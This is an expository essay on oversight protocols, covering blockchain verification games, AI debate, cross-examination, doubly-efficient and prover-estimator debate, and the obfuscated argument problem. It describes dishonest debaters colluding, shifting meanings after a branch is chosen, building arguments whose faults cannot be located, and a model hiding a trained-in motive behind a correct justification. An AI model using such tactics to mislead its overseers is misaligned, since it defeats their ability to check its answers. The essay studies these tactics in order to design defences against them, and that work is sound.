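*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) presents Truebit, a system that moves large calculations off the blockchain network. A solver does the calculation and posts an answer, and anyone who disagrees can challenge it by starting a "verification game". The solver posts fingerprints of its computation at c evenly spaced points, and the challenger names the first that differs from its own. They repeat this on the stretch just before that point until one step is left, and the network carries out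 that step. Either side loses if it misses a deadline. The game takes log t / log c rounds for a computation of t steps, so a trillion steps need 40 rounds with c = 2 but only ten with c = 16. As with the groups in the budget, using fewer rounds means posting more in each one.

Some problems can be checked in fewer steps. If the solver claims to have multiplied two large matrices, the challenger can point to one wrong entry in the result and post its own running sum for that entry. The solver then has to find a mistake in the running sum, and the network checks the one multiplication and addition that the solver names.

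Arbitrum is a similar system that now handles a large volume of real transactions. In its original design, described in *Arbitrum* (Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2018), anyone who makes or challenges a claim puts down a deposit. The two sides repeatedly halve the claim until they reach a single instruction, and the loser forfeits its deposit. On 12 February 2025, Arbitrum switched its main network to a newer protocol called BoLD. According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, disputing parties first narrow their disagreement to one block of transactions, then to one instruction inside it. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a computation of 2⁵⁵ steps, which would take 55 halvings. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), Arbitrum then held about $10 billion in assets, and an honest party would have to post at most about 60 transactions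 to win a challenge.

In all these systems, a claim stands if nobody challenges it within a set period, which is about a week for BoLD. They are therefore safe only if at least one honest party is checking. *Specular* (2022) adds that this party must also be online so that it can respond.

Teutsch and Reitwießner thought it unrealistic to assume that such a party exists. Checking costs money, and if solvers are nearly always honest, a checker who is paid only for finding errors will earn almost nothing and stop looking. They proposed forcing solvers to submit a wrong answer at random, about once in every thousand tasks, and paying a jackpot to whoever reports it. A checker then collects about once per thousand tasks, so the jackpot has to be at least a thousand times the cost of one check. They estimated that the fee to support all this would be 5 to 50 times the cost of the task itself,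 even though bisection leaves the judge little work.

Kalodner and colleagues found a further difficulty with paying checkers, which is that one checker can pose as several. Suppose checking costs 1, and each of m checkers receives 4.5/2ᵐ. Two checkers get 1.125 each, which covers their costs, but a third would bring the payment down to about 0.56, so the scheme should attract exactly two. However, one checker can register under two names, do the work once and collect 2.25. Others see two registered checkers and stay away. The network then has one checker but appears to have two independent ones, and if that one is dishonest or careless, nobody is checking. Kalodner and colleagues proved that every payment rule of this type has such an equilibrium when the game is repeated, even if using several names never pays in a single round.

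Opponents can also lose on purpose. In the original Arbitrum design, a claim that survives a challenge must be submitted again, giving others another chance to object, because the challenger could be an accomplice who lost deliberately to get a false claim approved. Alvarez and colleagues describe a related attack on the version of Arbitrum that BoLD replaced. One party backs a false claim while N − 1 accomplices back the true one, and each accomplice in turn loses to that party as slowly as possible. This delays the outcome by roughly 2N challenge periods, or about 20 weeks for a group of ten if each period is a week. BoLD prevents this by making parties commit to the whole history of the computation at the start. Each step then has only one move that a party can justify, and honest parties can continue from anyone's correct moves.

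Many dishonest claimants can also wear out an honest one. Under the older protocols, an honest party facing p rivals had to fight p disputes, one after another or all at once. Nehab and Teixeira's tournaments reduce the number of rounds to about log p, and *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) achieves a similar reduction on Bitcoin, whose programming language is much more limited.

Two AI debaters could collude, so Irving and colleagues make each debater's gain equal to the other's loss. They reject rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, because the two could then agree on a consistent lie.

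### How much the judge has to read

The judge in the budget debate has very little to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term debate query complexity for the smallest number of bits a judge must read to be sure of the answer, provided the honest debater plays well. The judge can choose each bit after seeing the earlier ones, and the debaters can write as much as they like.

They describe two ways to run the debate on a calculation laid out as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. In the first, as in the budget debate, the debaters move down from the output one gate at a time. The judge reads every move and then one bit of data, so the total number of bits is at most the circuit's depth plus one. In the second, the defender writes down the output of every gate at once, and the opponent names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log s bits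 for a circuit of s gates (all logarithms here are to base 2), plus its output and two inputs, for a total of log s + 3 bits. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the first method needs up to 1,001 bits and the second needs 23.

Checking whether the budget exceeds a limit takes roughly 100,000 gates, because it requires about a thousand additions of 21-bit numbers. The judge would read about 20 of the more than 21,000 bits of data.

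The second method also lets the judge delegate most of its work. If judging a debate normally requires a long calculation, the defender can write out that calculation too, and the opponent points to an alleged mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this approach to prove that their upper bound, a multiple of log n for n bits of data, holds for every problem in PSPACE.

The lower limit on the number of bits the judge must read comes from a counting argument. Each bit the judge reads can send it to one of two places next, so a judge who reads ℓ bits has fewer than 2^ℓ places it could ever look at. If the answer depends on all n bits of data, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, which requires at least log n reads. A judge who can choose at random still needs at least log n − 3 reads to be wrong no more than a third of the time.

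An older result seems to contradict this, but it doesn't count the work of reading the question. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved that a judge who makes some random choices can decide any problem in PSPACE while reading only a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the debate is. If the question includes a budget with a million invoices, reading them is most of the work.

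For a question about a million bits of data, the number of reads guaranteed to be enough depends on the size of the calculation. A circuit with a million gates needs at most 23 reads, and one with a trillion gates needs at most 43, which is still very few for checking a trillion operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 reads are enough however complex the question is, but that figure is slightly too low. Twenty is log n, where n is the number of bits, and it is the fewest reads any judge could manage when every bit matters.

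The number of bits is only part of a human judge's workload. In the million-gate case, 20 of the 23 bits only identify which gate to check, and the check itself is a single logic operation. In the budget example, the judge finds an invoice and compares two numbers. In a medical diagnosis, the opponent might point to a claim about how two drugs interact, and a judge who has read only a few words of the debate may need hours to understand the claim.

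The debaters do far more work than the judge. The defender writes out every gate, and the opponent must find a faulty one among perhaps a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that debaters can always do this. They leave open whether the judge's work stays as small when the debaters have realistically limited computing power.

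## Fixing the answers before the branch is chosen

In the budget debate, the defender states all four subtotals before the opponent picks one. If the order were reversed, passing the check would be no evidence that the total is right. Suppose the true total is 1,990,000, the model reports 2,000,000, and the overseer announces which block they will examine before seeing any subtotals. If they choose the second block, the model reports its true cost of 590,000 and adds the extra 10,000 to the first block, reporting 490,000 instead of 480,000. If they choose the first block, the model reports that one correctly and adds the 10,000 to the second. In both cases the four figures add up to 2,000,000 and every figure below the chosen block is true, so all 1,024 paths would pass the check.

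The descent property doesn't help here, because it applies to a single tree. The model is building a different tree for each path and putting the fault off the path the overseer checks. An overseer who followed several paths could catch this by comparing the answers, since the first block would cost 490,000 on one path and 480,000 on another.

For the budget, the model only needs to commit to its figures one level at a time. Once it has recorded the four subtotals, at least one of them is wrong, and the descent property holds for whatever figures the model invents below the wrong one. This works because a figure like 600,000 means the same thing wherever the debate goes next, which isn't always true of a claim in words.

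### A word with two meanings

Barnes and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a defender claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The defender splits this into two subclaims, that there are three primes up to 5 and two primes between 5 and 10. The first subclaim is true, and the second is true only if "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

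| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes in the range? | Does adding the two counts give the number of primes up to 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Includes 5 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, it counts 5 twice |
| Excludes 5 | No, only 7 | Yes |

Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but the defender can wait to choose one until the opponent has chosen which step to dispute. If the opponent disputes the second count, the defender lists 5 and 7. If the opponent disputes the addition, the defender replies that the range starts after 5. Each answer looks fine to a judge who sees only that branch.

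One question would settle the meaning of "between", but the debates over physics problems produced harder cases. In one problem, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase would make the water spill only if the term also includes the air.

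Barnes and colleagues report that the honest debater's attempts to explain the switch to the judge didn't work reliably. Each argument was limited to 250 characters, and the phrase had several other possible meanings, depending on whether "displacement" referred to volume or weight, and to water or air. The judge also couldn't simply rule against anyone who was ambiguous, because an honest debater with 250 characters will be ambiguous as well.

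### Questioning a copy that has not seen the rest

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to deal with this. A debater asks a question about something the other side wrote earlier, and a copy of the other debater, in the state it was in just after writing that text, answers. The 2020 rules limit the question and the answer to 200 characters each. The debater can then show the exchange to the judge in place of an argument. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on it unless a debater quotes it.

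The copy's context includes the debate only up to the point where it wrote the text. It leaves out the later objections, the branch the debate took and the other copies' answers, so the copy has no basis for choosing the most convenient meaning. Developers can easily arrange this with a language model by running the same model again with the later messages deleted. The wording of the question can still reveal which branch the opponent plans to attack, so the opponent should use the same wording for every branch.

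In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could ask the copies whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If they usually answer "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling water. If they usually answer "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If they refuse to answer, the honest debater can rephrase the question and then show the judge that they evaded it.

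Cross-examination works even if the copies lie, as long as they all tell the same lie. A consistent lie fixes the tree, and if the root of a fixed tree is false, the tree contains a fault the opponent can look for. If the copies contradict each other, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times. If the copies give each of two answers half the time, all ten answers will agree 1 time in 512. If they give one answer 90 percent of the time, ten questions will produce a contradiction about 65 percent of the time.

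The judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a debater caught misleading the judge should lose. Applying this rule is easier than weighing two long arguments, but the judge still has to decide whether two answers really conflict. One commenter on the report pointed out that "dog" and "canine" are different words for the same answer.

The rules also let the questioner choose which answers the judge sees, which can hurt an honest debater. If an honest model makes a slip in 5 percent of its answers, a dishonest opponent who asks ten times has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one to quote. Another commenter worried about questions so obscure that two honest copies would answer them differently. Showing the judge all ten answers would probably help, since one slip alongside nine consistent answers looks very different from an even split.

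Barnes and colleagues also worried that training might never settle on a stable way to play. A debater does better when its own copies give the same answers but its opponent, also a copy of the same model, can't predict them. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they make the same move. They think this game has no equilibrium.

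Testing the method on people is awkward because nobody can copy a person. One proposal was to send each debater's partner out of the room. If a debater seems to have changed the meaning of a term, the partner comes back, sees the debate only up to the relevant point and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then tries to tell the two answers apart, and the challenger's team wins if the guess is right. Barnes and colleagues had not tried this when they published it. A commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than a 50 percent chance of winning should challenge whether or not it suspects anything.

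### What separation adds in theory

Complexity theorists have long studied proofs in which a verifier questions several provers who can't communicate. A colouring puzzle shows why the separation matters. Suppose four points are each joined to the other three, and a model claims to have coloured them red, green and blue so that no two joined points match. This is impossible, because two of the four points must share a colour and every pair is joined.

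If the overseer asks the model about a pair of points together, the model can answer "red and blue" whichever pair the overseer chooses. If the overseer instead asks one copy about one of the points and a second copy about the other, each copy sees only its own point. The copies' answers then amount to a fixed colour for each of the four points, and at least one of the six pairs must match. Checking a random pair exposes the lie at least one time in six, and an opponent who knows what the copies will answer can choose a matching pair. The copies must not know which of them is which, or one could always answer red and the other blue. The overseer can guard against this by sometimes asking both about the same point.

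With only four points, the model could write down its colours before the overseer chose a pair, but no transcript could hold a colouring of 2¹⁰⁰ points. A short program can still describe a network that large by working out, for any two points, whether a line joins them. The copies don't have to write the colouring down. As long as each copy's answer depends only on the point it is asked about, the answers form a fixed colouring that the judge can consult one point at a time.

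Separation raises the theoretical reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP for this reason. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check, such as colouring a network described by a short program. It contains PSPACE and is probably larger. Without separated copies, debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can work out who would win by searching all possible transcripts while storing only one at a time. The memory needed for one transcript can't hold the table of answers that separated copies provide. The same difference exists in proofs without debate, where a verifier can check PSPACE problems by questioning one prover and NEXP problems by questioning two separated provers.

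Barnes and colleagues apply this to the halving method for long computations. The defender has to describe the computation's state at the midpoint, but if that state is too large to write down, any description is ambiguous in the same way as "the iceberg". With cross-examination, the opponent can ask copies for any single digit of the state at any step. If the copies give one answer to each such question more than half the time, these majority answers define a complete history, and the opponent can keep halving it until a single bad step remains. If the defender then changes a digit to make that step look right, the opponent can show the judge the copies' answers for that digit.

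These results assume perfect players. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, an online essay that compares several oversight methods by complexity class, explains that if a method reaches a class, an optimal model's answers would be correct, but a person might not be able to confirm them. A commenter objected that no physical machine could play optimally on problems this hard, so an argument about optimal play doesn't establish that a real trained model is safe. In the network example, the opponent would have to find a matching pair among 2¹⁰⁰ points.

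### Committing to the text with a hash tree

A model that can write out its whole tree can also commit to it by building a hash tree over the nodes, like the Merkle trees that let referees confirm a piece of a computer's memory. The model sends the overseer only the fingerprint at the top. The overseer then chooses a path, and the model reveals each figure on it along with the fingerprints that connect that figure to the top. For the budget's 1,365 nodes, this takes at most 11 fingerprints per figure. Once the model has sent the top fingerprint, it can't change a subtotal to suit the overseer's choice, because the new figure would not match that fingerprint.

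Kilian's *A Note on Efficient Zero-Knowledge Proofs and Arguments* (1992) uses this idea in a general proof method. The prover encodes the proof so that it can be checked in a few places, commits to it with a hash tree, and reveals only the places the verifier picks at random. The method is sound only against provers with limited computing power, because a prover with unlimited power could find two texts with the same hash.

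A fingerprint fixes the words but not what they mean. The defender in the primes example could commit to the sentence "there are two primes between 5 and 10" and still decide later whether "between" includes 5. The defender could put a definition in the tree before committing, but someone would have to anticipate every such question, and definitions contain ambiguous words too. A saved copy of the model can answer questions nobody anticipated, but its answers may vary from one run to the next, so it is a looser commitment.

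Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a hash tree to do without an opponent. They consider a long computation that repeatedly needs a human to judge a question. The model answers each question and commits to the whole list of questions and answers. It then uses Kilian's method to prove that the computation gives the claimed result with those answers, and the overseer checks a few of them, chosen at random, against real human judgement.

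This requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its result must stay the same when up to a given share of the answers is wrong. If that share is 5 percent, the result can be false only if more than 5 percent of the answers are wrong, and 59 random checks would then find a wrong answer at least 95 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This would not help with the budget total, because a single false line can change it. They also cite a proof that no single-prover method can be efficient for every computation of this kind, because the result may depend on every answer being right.

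### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* keeps the opponent but removes the need for debaters with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater does little more work than solving the problem directly would take, while the judge does much less. The method is for tasks that depend on human judgement, such as reviewing a long legal contract. Many well-known methods for checking a single prover require an exact mathematical definition of the whole task, and nobody has such a definition for a person's opinion of a contract clause.

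Everyone starts with the same written procedure, which may include instructions like "decide whether this clause is ambiguous". The defender carries it out and writes down the result of every step. The opponent also carries it out, compares the results, and names one step it thinks is wrong, along with the earlier entries that step depends on. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, consulting a person if the step needs human judgement. The defender wins if the step is correct, and otherwise the opponent wins. Because the defender has already written the full record, it can't change an entry after the opponent names it.

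An honest debater wins this game even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. When it defends, its record contains no false step, and when it opposes, it can carry out every step itself and so find any false one. The assumption that it can carry out every step is a large one, since it rules out arguments whose faulty step no debater can find.

The paper classes this as debate with cross-examination because the judge can read selected parts of the record and the rules allow separate copies to be questioned. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used "cross-examination" for just the written record and the single disputed step, without copies.

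The paper also gives a version without cross-examination, which uses the halving method from the debates over long simulations. The judge has to read each midpoint, so the work grows with the amount of memory the computation uses. In the table below, T is the number of steps in the procedure, S is the memory it uses, and l is the length of a question to a person. K measures how sensitive the final result is to small changes in human judgement. Each entry shows how the work grows, ignoring constant factors.

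| Version | Work for an honest debater | Work for the judge | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Written record | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Uncertain human judgement | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

#### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a clause is ambiguous, so the last version treats each human judgement as probabilistic. At every step, the defender states the probability that the answer is yes. The debaters then use that probability to draw a yes or no at random, and the procedure continues from that answer.

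Neither debater can be trusted to make the draw alone, because of the problem with hand-picked noise that Irving and colleagues described. Instead, separate copies of the two debaters each supply a number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, which gives a truly random result if either number is truly random. They answer yes if the result is no greater than the stated probability.

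The opponent can stop the debate at any step and dispute the defender's probability. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The defender leaves out one study and estimates a 75 percent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the opponent disputes this, the judge asks many people about that study. The defender wins if the share who find one is close enough to 75 percent. If the opponent never stops the debate, the judge accepts the final answer in the record.

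A true claim wins such a debate at least 60 percent of the time, and a false one at most 40 percent. Repeating the debate about 65 times and taking the majority verdict would raise the chance of a correct verdict to 95 percent. A claim counts as true here if the procedure would end in yes at least two-thirds of the time, and as false if it would do so less than one-third of the time. The theorem does not cover questions in between, where careful people following the same procedure would often reach opposite conclusions.

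The number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the procedure, but it can still be very large. When K is 1, a change of one percentage point in every human judgement moves the final probability by at most about one point. Even then, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million judgements of the single disputed step, because the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in the defender's estimate. A protocol that tolerated larger errors would need far fewer. The authors also checked a version of the theorem, with somewhat different constants, using the proof assistant Lean.

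The number of judgements needed also rises quickly with K. Suppose a contract has 100 clauses, a reviewer approves each one with 99 percent probability, and the contract passes only if the reviewer approves them all. It then passes about 37 percent of the time, but only 13 percent if the probability for each clause drops to 98 percent. A one-point change per clause moves the result by 23 points, so K is at least 23 and K² is over 500. Even without the large constant, that is more judgements than someone would make by reading every clause once. According to the paper, the method saves work only when K is small compared with the square root of the number of steps.

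#### What the theorem assumes

The debaters must predict human judgement very accurately on any question. During training, they rely on what they have already learned about people's opinions, and only the judge's questions go to real people. After training, the debate runs without people, and the user trusts the defender's answer unless the opponent objects. If the defender and opponent share the same wrong idea of what people would say, they could therefore agree on a wrong answer.

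The theorem also assumes that human judgement is the standard of correctness. It allows for people who disagree with each other, but not for questions that most people get wrong. The paper leaves open whether a similar method could work when human judgement is wrong on some questions, and what to do when the model's computation has no written version of reasonable length that a person could check.

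Chen and colleagues add that the two models need roughly equal abilities and that one of them must be truthful, which may not be realistic. Training them against each other is meant to produce truthfulness, but it works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### A correct justification may not be the model's reason

Doubly-efficient debate also covers problems where nobody gives the model a procedure for finding the answer. The model proposes an answer, such as a plan for studying caffeine, and writes a step-by-step justification for it. The agreed procedure is then to check the justification, which takes as much work as before. The theorem applies no matter how the model found the answer.

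Suppose the model reached a budget total of 1,990,000 by adding 2 percent to last year's figure, and happened to be right. It could then add up the invoices and build a tree with no faults. Every check would rightly pass because the total is correct, and that is enough for an overseer to approve this year's budget. But if the overseer assumes from the clean tree that the model reached its total by adding up the invoices, and stops checking, the same shortcut may give a wrong total next year.

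The justification can also hide the model's motive. A model might recommend a supplier because its training rewarded favouring that company, then justify the choice by showing that the supplier is the cheapest. If it is, the overseer can confirm this by checking the prices in the tree, but that doesn't prove that the model chose the supplier for its price, or that it would have chosen a cheaper rival if there had been one.

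*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes its protocols as a type of process-based feedback, in which the judge confirms that the model reached its answer by reasoning the judge would endorse. That description fits when the model follows a given procedure and its answer is the last line of the record. When the model gives its answer first, a successful check shows only that acceptable reasoning leads to that answer, not that the model used that reasoning.

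Cross-examination can't establish what the model relied on, because every copy has the same training and may give the same invented reason. To find out, an overseer has to change the input and see whether the answer changes. For the budget, they could alter last year's total and leave this year's invoices as they are. If the answer changes, the model was using last year's total, even if its tree doesn't show that.

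## Errors that no one can locate

An opponent can know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Suppose an opponent in the budget debate has the bank's figure for the department's spending, 1,990,000, but hasn't seen any invoices. It knows the reported total of 2,000,000 is false. But when the defender lists four subtotals, the opponent has no reason to pick one over another, and the same is true at every level below. It reaches the false line with probability (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024, the same as a random path. If it also has the bank's totals for each group of 64 lines, it can follow the error for two levels but has to guess at the remaining three, so it reaches the false line with probability 1/64.

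In this case the opponent could show the judge the bank statement. The difficulty comes when the opponent rejects the answer for a reason the judge can't check, such as long experience with similar problems. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that people defending wrong answers could often put their opponents in this position. It called this the obfuscated argument problem, in which a false argument has so many plausible steps that neither debater can find the faulty one.

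### The physics debates

The problem appeared in the same debates between people over physics questions that led to cross-examination. The debaters knew physics and the judges mostly didn't. Many of the first judges, recruited online, were inattentive, so the researchers added a screening test and accepted only people who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

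By then they had changed the rules to stop several simpler tricks. Debaters had to state explicit claims, so they couldn't dodge questions, and cross-examination exposed shifts in meaning. Debaters also lost a small part of their score when they chose the next branch, which discouraged them from repeatedly returning to the same points. These rules didn't help against a long argument with one well-hidden mistake. Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied, and they published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of these trees, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. A commenter noticed that in the ball example the honest debater had doubted every part equally, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

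One recipe for an argument whose errors no one can locate starts with a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of those statements in the same way. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support nearly anything.

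In formal logic, someone can defend a false statement F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claiming both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, and the second counts as true because its condition is false. Barnes and Christiano show how to split each claim again, using a new 50-50 statement each time, so that exactly one of the four resulting claims is false. Ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and nobody can find it without working out which of the 50-50 statements are true.

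They also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has found. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so an honest debater can prove that it has factors without naming them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. If both debaters look only for the smaller of the two primes, exactly one of these claims is false. An opponent who could reliably tell which one could quickly factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly halving the range.

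### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on an opponent has four premises:

1. A model can know an answer for reasons that it can't put into a short argument a layperson could check.
2. For many false answers, a dishonest debater can build a long argument with very few faulty steps, which neither debater can locate.
3. Honest arguments for true answers can also be long, and so dependent on every step that one mistake would ruin them.
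4. The honest debater can't convince the judge that someone would have found a mistake in its own argument if there were one.

If all four hold, the judge sees the same thing in both cases. One debater says a long argument is probably sound, and the other says it contains a mistake but can't say where.

The first premise seems the safest. Barnes told Filan that debate is very inefficient at extracting knowledge of the form "this heuristic worked on all the training data", because checking it would mean going through the data. Similarly, an expert who answers a physics question by instinct has to build an argument from simpler principles to persuade the judge, and experience with answering by instinct may not help the expert find a mistake in someone else's long argument.

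The physics debates support the next two premises, though not conclusively. Two honest argument trees had about 30 nodes each, with less than half of each tree expanded. At the leaves, the two sides disagreed by at most a few percentage points, such as 100 percent against 96, so a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a leaf to favour the honest side. But when a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the mistakes in the dishonest trees, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically, so a fresh expert might have found some of them.

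The fourth premise fails for RSA-2048, so Barnes and Christiano didn't expect that example to cause trouble in practice. The honest debater can explain that checking a proof about a primality test is far easier than finding a factor. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence for it, while failing to find a factor is almost no evidence that there isn't one. In the physics debates, the two kinds of argument looked much more alike. Mathematicians have also accepted some false proofs for years, so even experts can overestimate how easily they would notice a mistake.

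### Why the judge can't reject every suspicious argument

If a judge rejected any argument that the opponent said contained a fault nobody can locate, a dishonest opponent could defeat a correct budget just by claiming it had such a fault. The judge could not tell this false claim from a true one, because nobody finds a fault in either case.

Checking a few steps hardly helps, since even finding no errors on a hundred paths barely lowered the probability that one line in the budget was false. Asking how confident everyone is in each step doesn't help much either. A judge who is 99.9 percent sure of each of 1,024 steps, and treats them as independent, should be only 36 percent sure that they are all correct, even when every step is correct.

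Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random search would find its flaws. This requires the argument to be either small enough for the search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong. They thought many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

### Trying to make the fault findable

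If the argument is short enough, the debaters can write all of it down, as in doubly-efficient debate, and check every step. But this loses most of the benefit of using a tree. Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters have only polynomial time, the method can solve only problems in the class MA, meaning those whose answers have a short proof that a randomised algorithm can check quickly.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why checking one branch saves work only if the opponent can locate an error. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps that only models can follow, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge, so writing everything out takes a million steps. If the opponent can name one bad model-level step, the debaters need to write only the original 1,000 steps and the 1,000 inside the disputed one. But if the defender fills the original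 list with answers the opponent can't judge, the opponent has to expand every entry, which takes the full million steps.

The same essay suggests letting the opponent test whether the defender can solve the kind of problem it relies on solving. In the RSA example, the opponent could multiply two large primes and ask the defender to find them, already knowing the answer. If the defender fails, there is little reason to trust its claim to have ruled out factors of RSA-2048. The essay says this works in some examples and fails in others. It is harder to see how an opponent would build a similar problem with a hidden answer for a question about an iceberg.

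A commenter on *Debate update* proposed a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may have no reason beyond a feeling that one way of setting up a problem is messy and another is clean, which is hard to defend to a layperson.

#### Arguments that defeat bad arguments

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that would show a person why it is bad. A misleading defeater is itself a bad argument, so it has a defeater too. The judge can then evaluate each statement as it comes, without having to trust that every good answer has a tree of checkable steps.

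Under Demski's rules, a debater gains one point for convincingly defeating the previous statement, and the debater whose statement was defeated loses two. The larger penalty discourages debaters from lying in the hope of having the last word. Suppose the debate has a 10 percent chance of ending after each statement, and a debater tells a lie that the other side is sure to refute if the debate continues. With a penalty of one point, the debater gains 1 point and loses 0.9 on average, so the lie is worth telling. With a penalty of two points, the average loss is 1.8, so the debater does better to concede.

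In the comments, Rohin Shah objected that this fails if honest arguments can have convincing but dishonest defeaters. The first debater can then lie, and the second may concede because an honest refutation would only attract another dishonest reply. Demski accepted that if there is always another dishonest reply, a judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play, and that the essay gives little reason to prefer the unequal payoffs. Shah in turn dropped the claim that Demski's assumption implies that good answers have checkable trees. Demski still hoped that dishonest defeaters, though they exist, are harder to find during training.

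Assuming that a simple defeater exists doesn't remove obfuscated arguments, because the debaters still have to find it. In a list of 1,024 claims, the defeater is to point at the false one. A debater who can't find it can only say that one of the claims is wrong, which won't satisfy a judge who has heard the same complaint about sound arguments.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the opponent doesn't need to find the fault. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and indicates whether that probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover can't find a mistake in the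 estimator's probabilities, it gains nothing by challenging them.

Suppose a prover claims that a drug works and cites five clinical trials, any three of which would be enough if they are sound. The judge can check one trial. The debate then has three stages:

1. The estimator gives a probability that the drug works. A trusted random draw turns this into a yes or a no, and the prover earns 0.36 if the result matches its claim.
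2. The prover says whether that probability is too low or too high, and lists the trials. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of sound and unsound trials, and a second draw picks one combination. This counts as 1 if at least three trials are sound and 0 if not. If the prover said "too low", it earns 0.6 times the difference between this result and the estimator's first probability.
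3. The prover picks one trial and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too low or too high. A copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, and the judge decides whether the trial is sound. If the prover said "too low", it earns 1 or 0 for the judge's answer, minus the estimator's probability.

If the prover says "too high", the sign of the payoff is reversed. If it says "about right", it earns nothing at that stage. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. In a deeper tree, the second stage repeats at every level, with higher stakes each time.

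Suppose all five trials are sound and the prover is honest. The table gives its average earnings for three ways the estimator might answer.

| Estimator's probabilities | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 100%, each trial 100% | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Drug 20%, each trial 100% | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Drug 20%, each trial 52% | 0.07 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

An estimator that reports false doubt about the drug lowers its penalty by 0.29 at the start. It can then report honestly on the trials and contradict its first answer, or stay consistent with that answer. To stay consistent, it must assign an 80 percent chance that at least three trials are unsound, and so give each trial at most a 52 percent chance of being sound. The judge's check then exposes the error. Either way, its total penalty is higher than if it had been honest.

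Now suppose that three of the five trials are unsound and neither model can identify which. The estimator can assign a probability of 0 percent to the drug working, 100 percent to exactly three trials being unsound, and 40 percent to each trial being sound. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in the first two stages. In the third, it has no basis for choosing one trial over another. If it answers "too low", it has a 40 percent chance of gaining 0.6 and a 60 percent chance of losing 0.4. Its average gain is zero, so the estimator has defeated the argument without locating any faulty trial.

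#### The stability assumption

This works for an honest prover only if small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a combining step ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim differs from its true answer with probability at most ε. In the drug example, the conclusion changes only if at least three trials fail together. If each fails with probability 10 percent, the chance of three failing is at most 5 × 10 / 3, or about 17 percent, so ρ is 5/3. The stakes of 0.36, 0.6 and 1 are powers of 1/ρ.

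The paper's example is a claim that most published studies support a drug. If 200 of 300 studies do, at least 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong for the claim to be false. This gives ρ = 200/50 = 4, and the ratio is the same for any number of studies in the same proportions.

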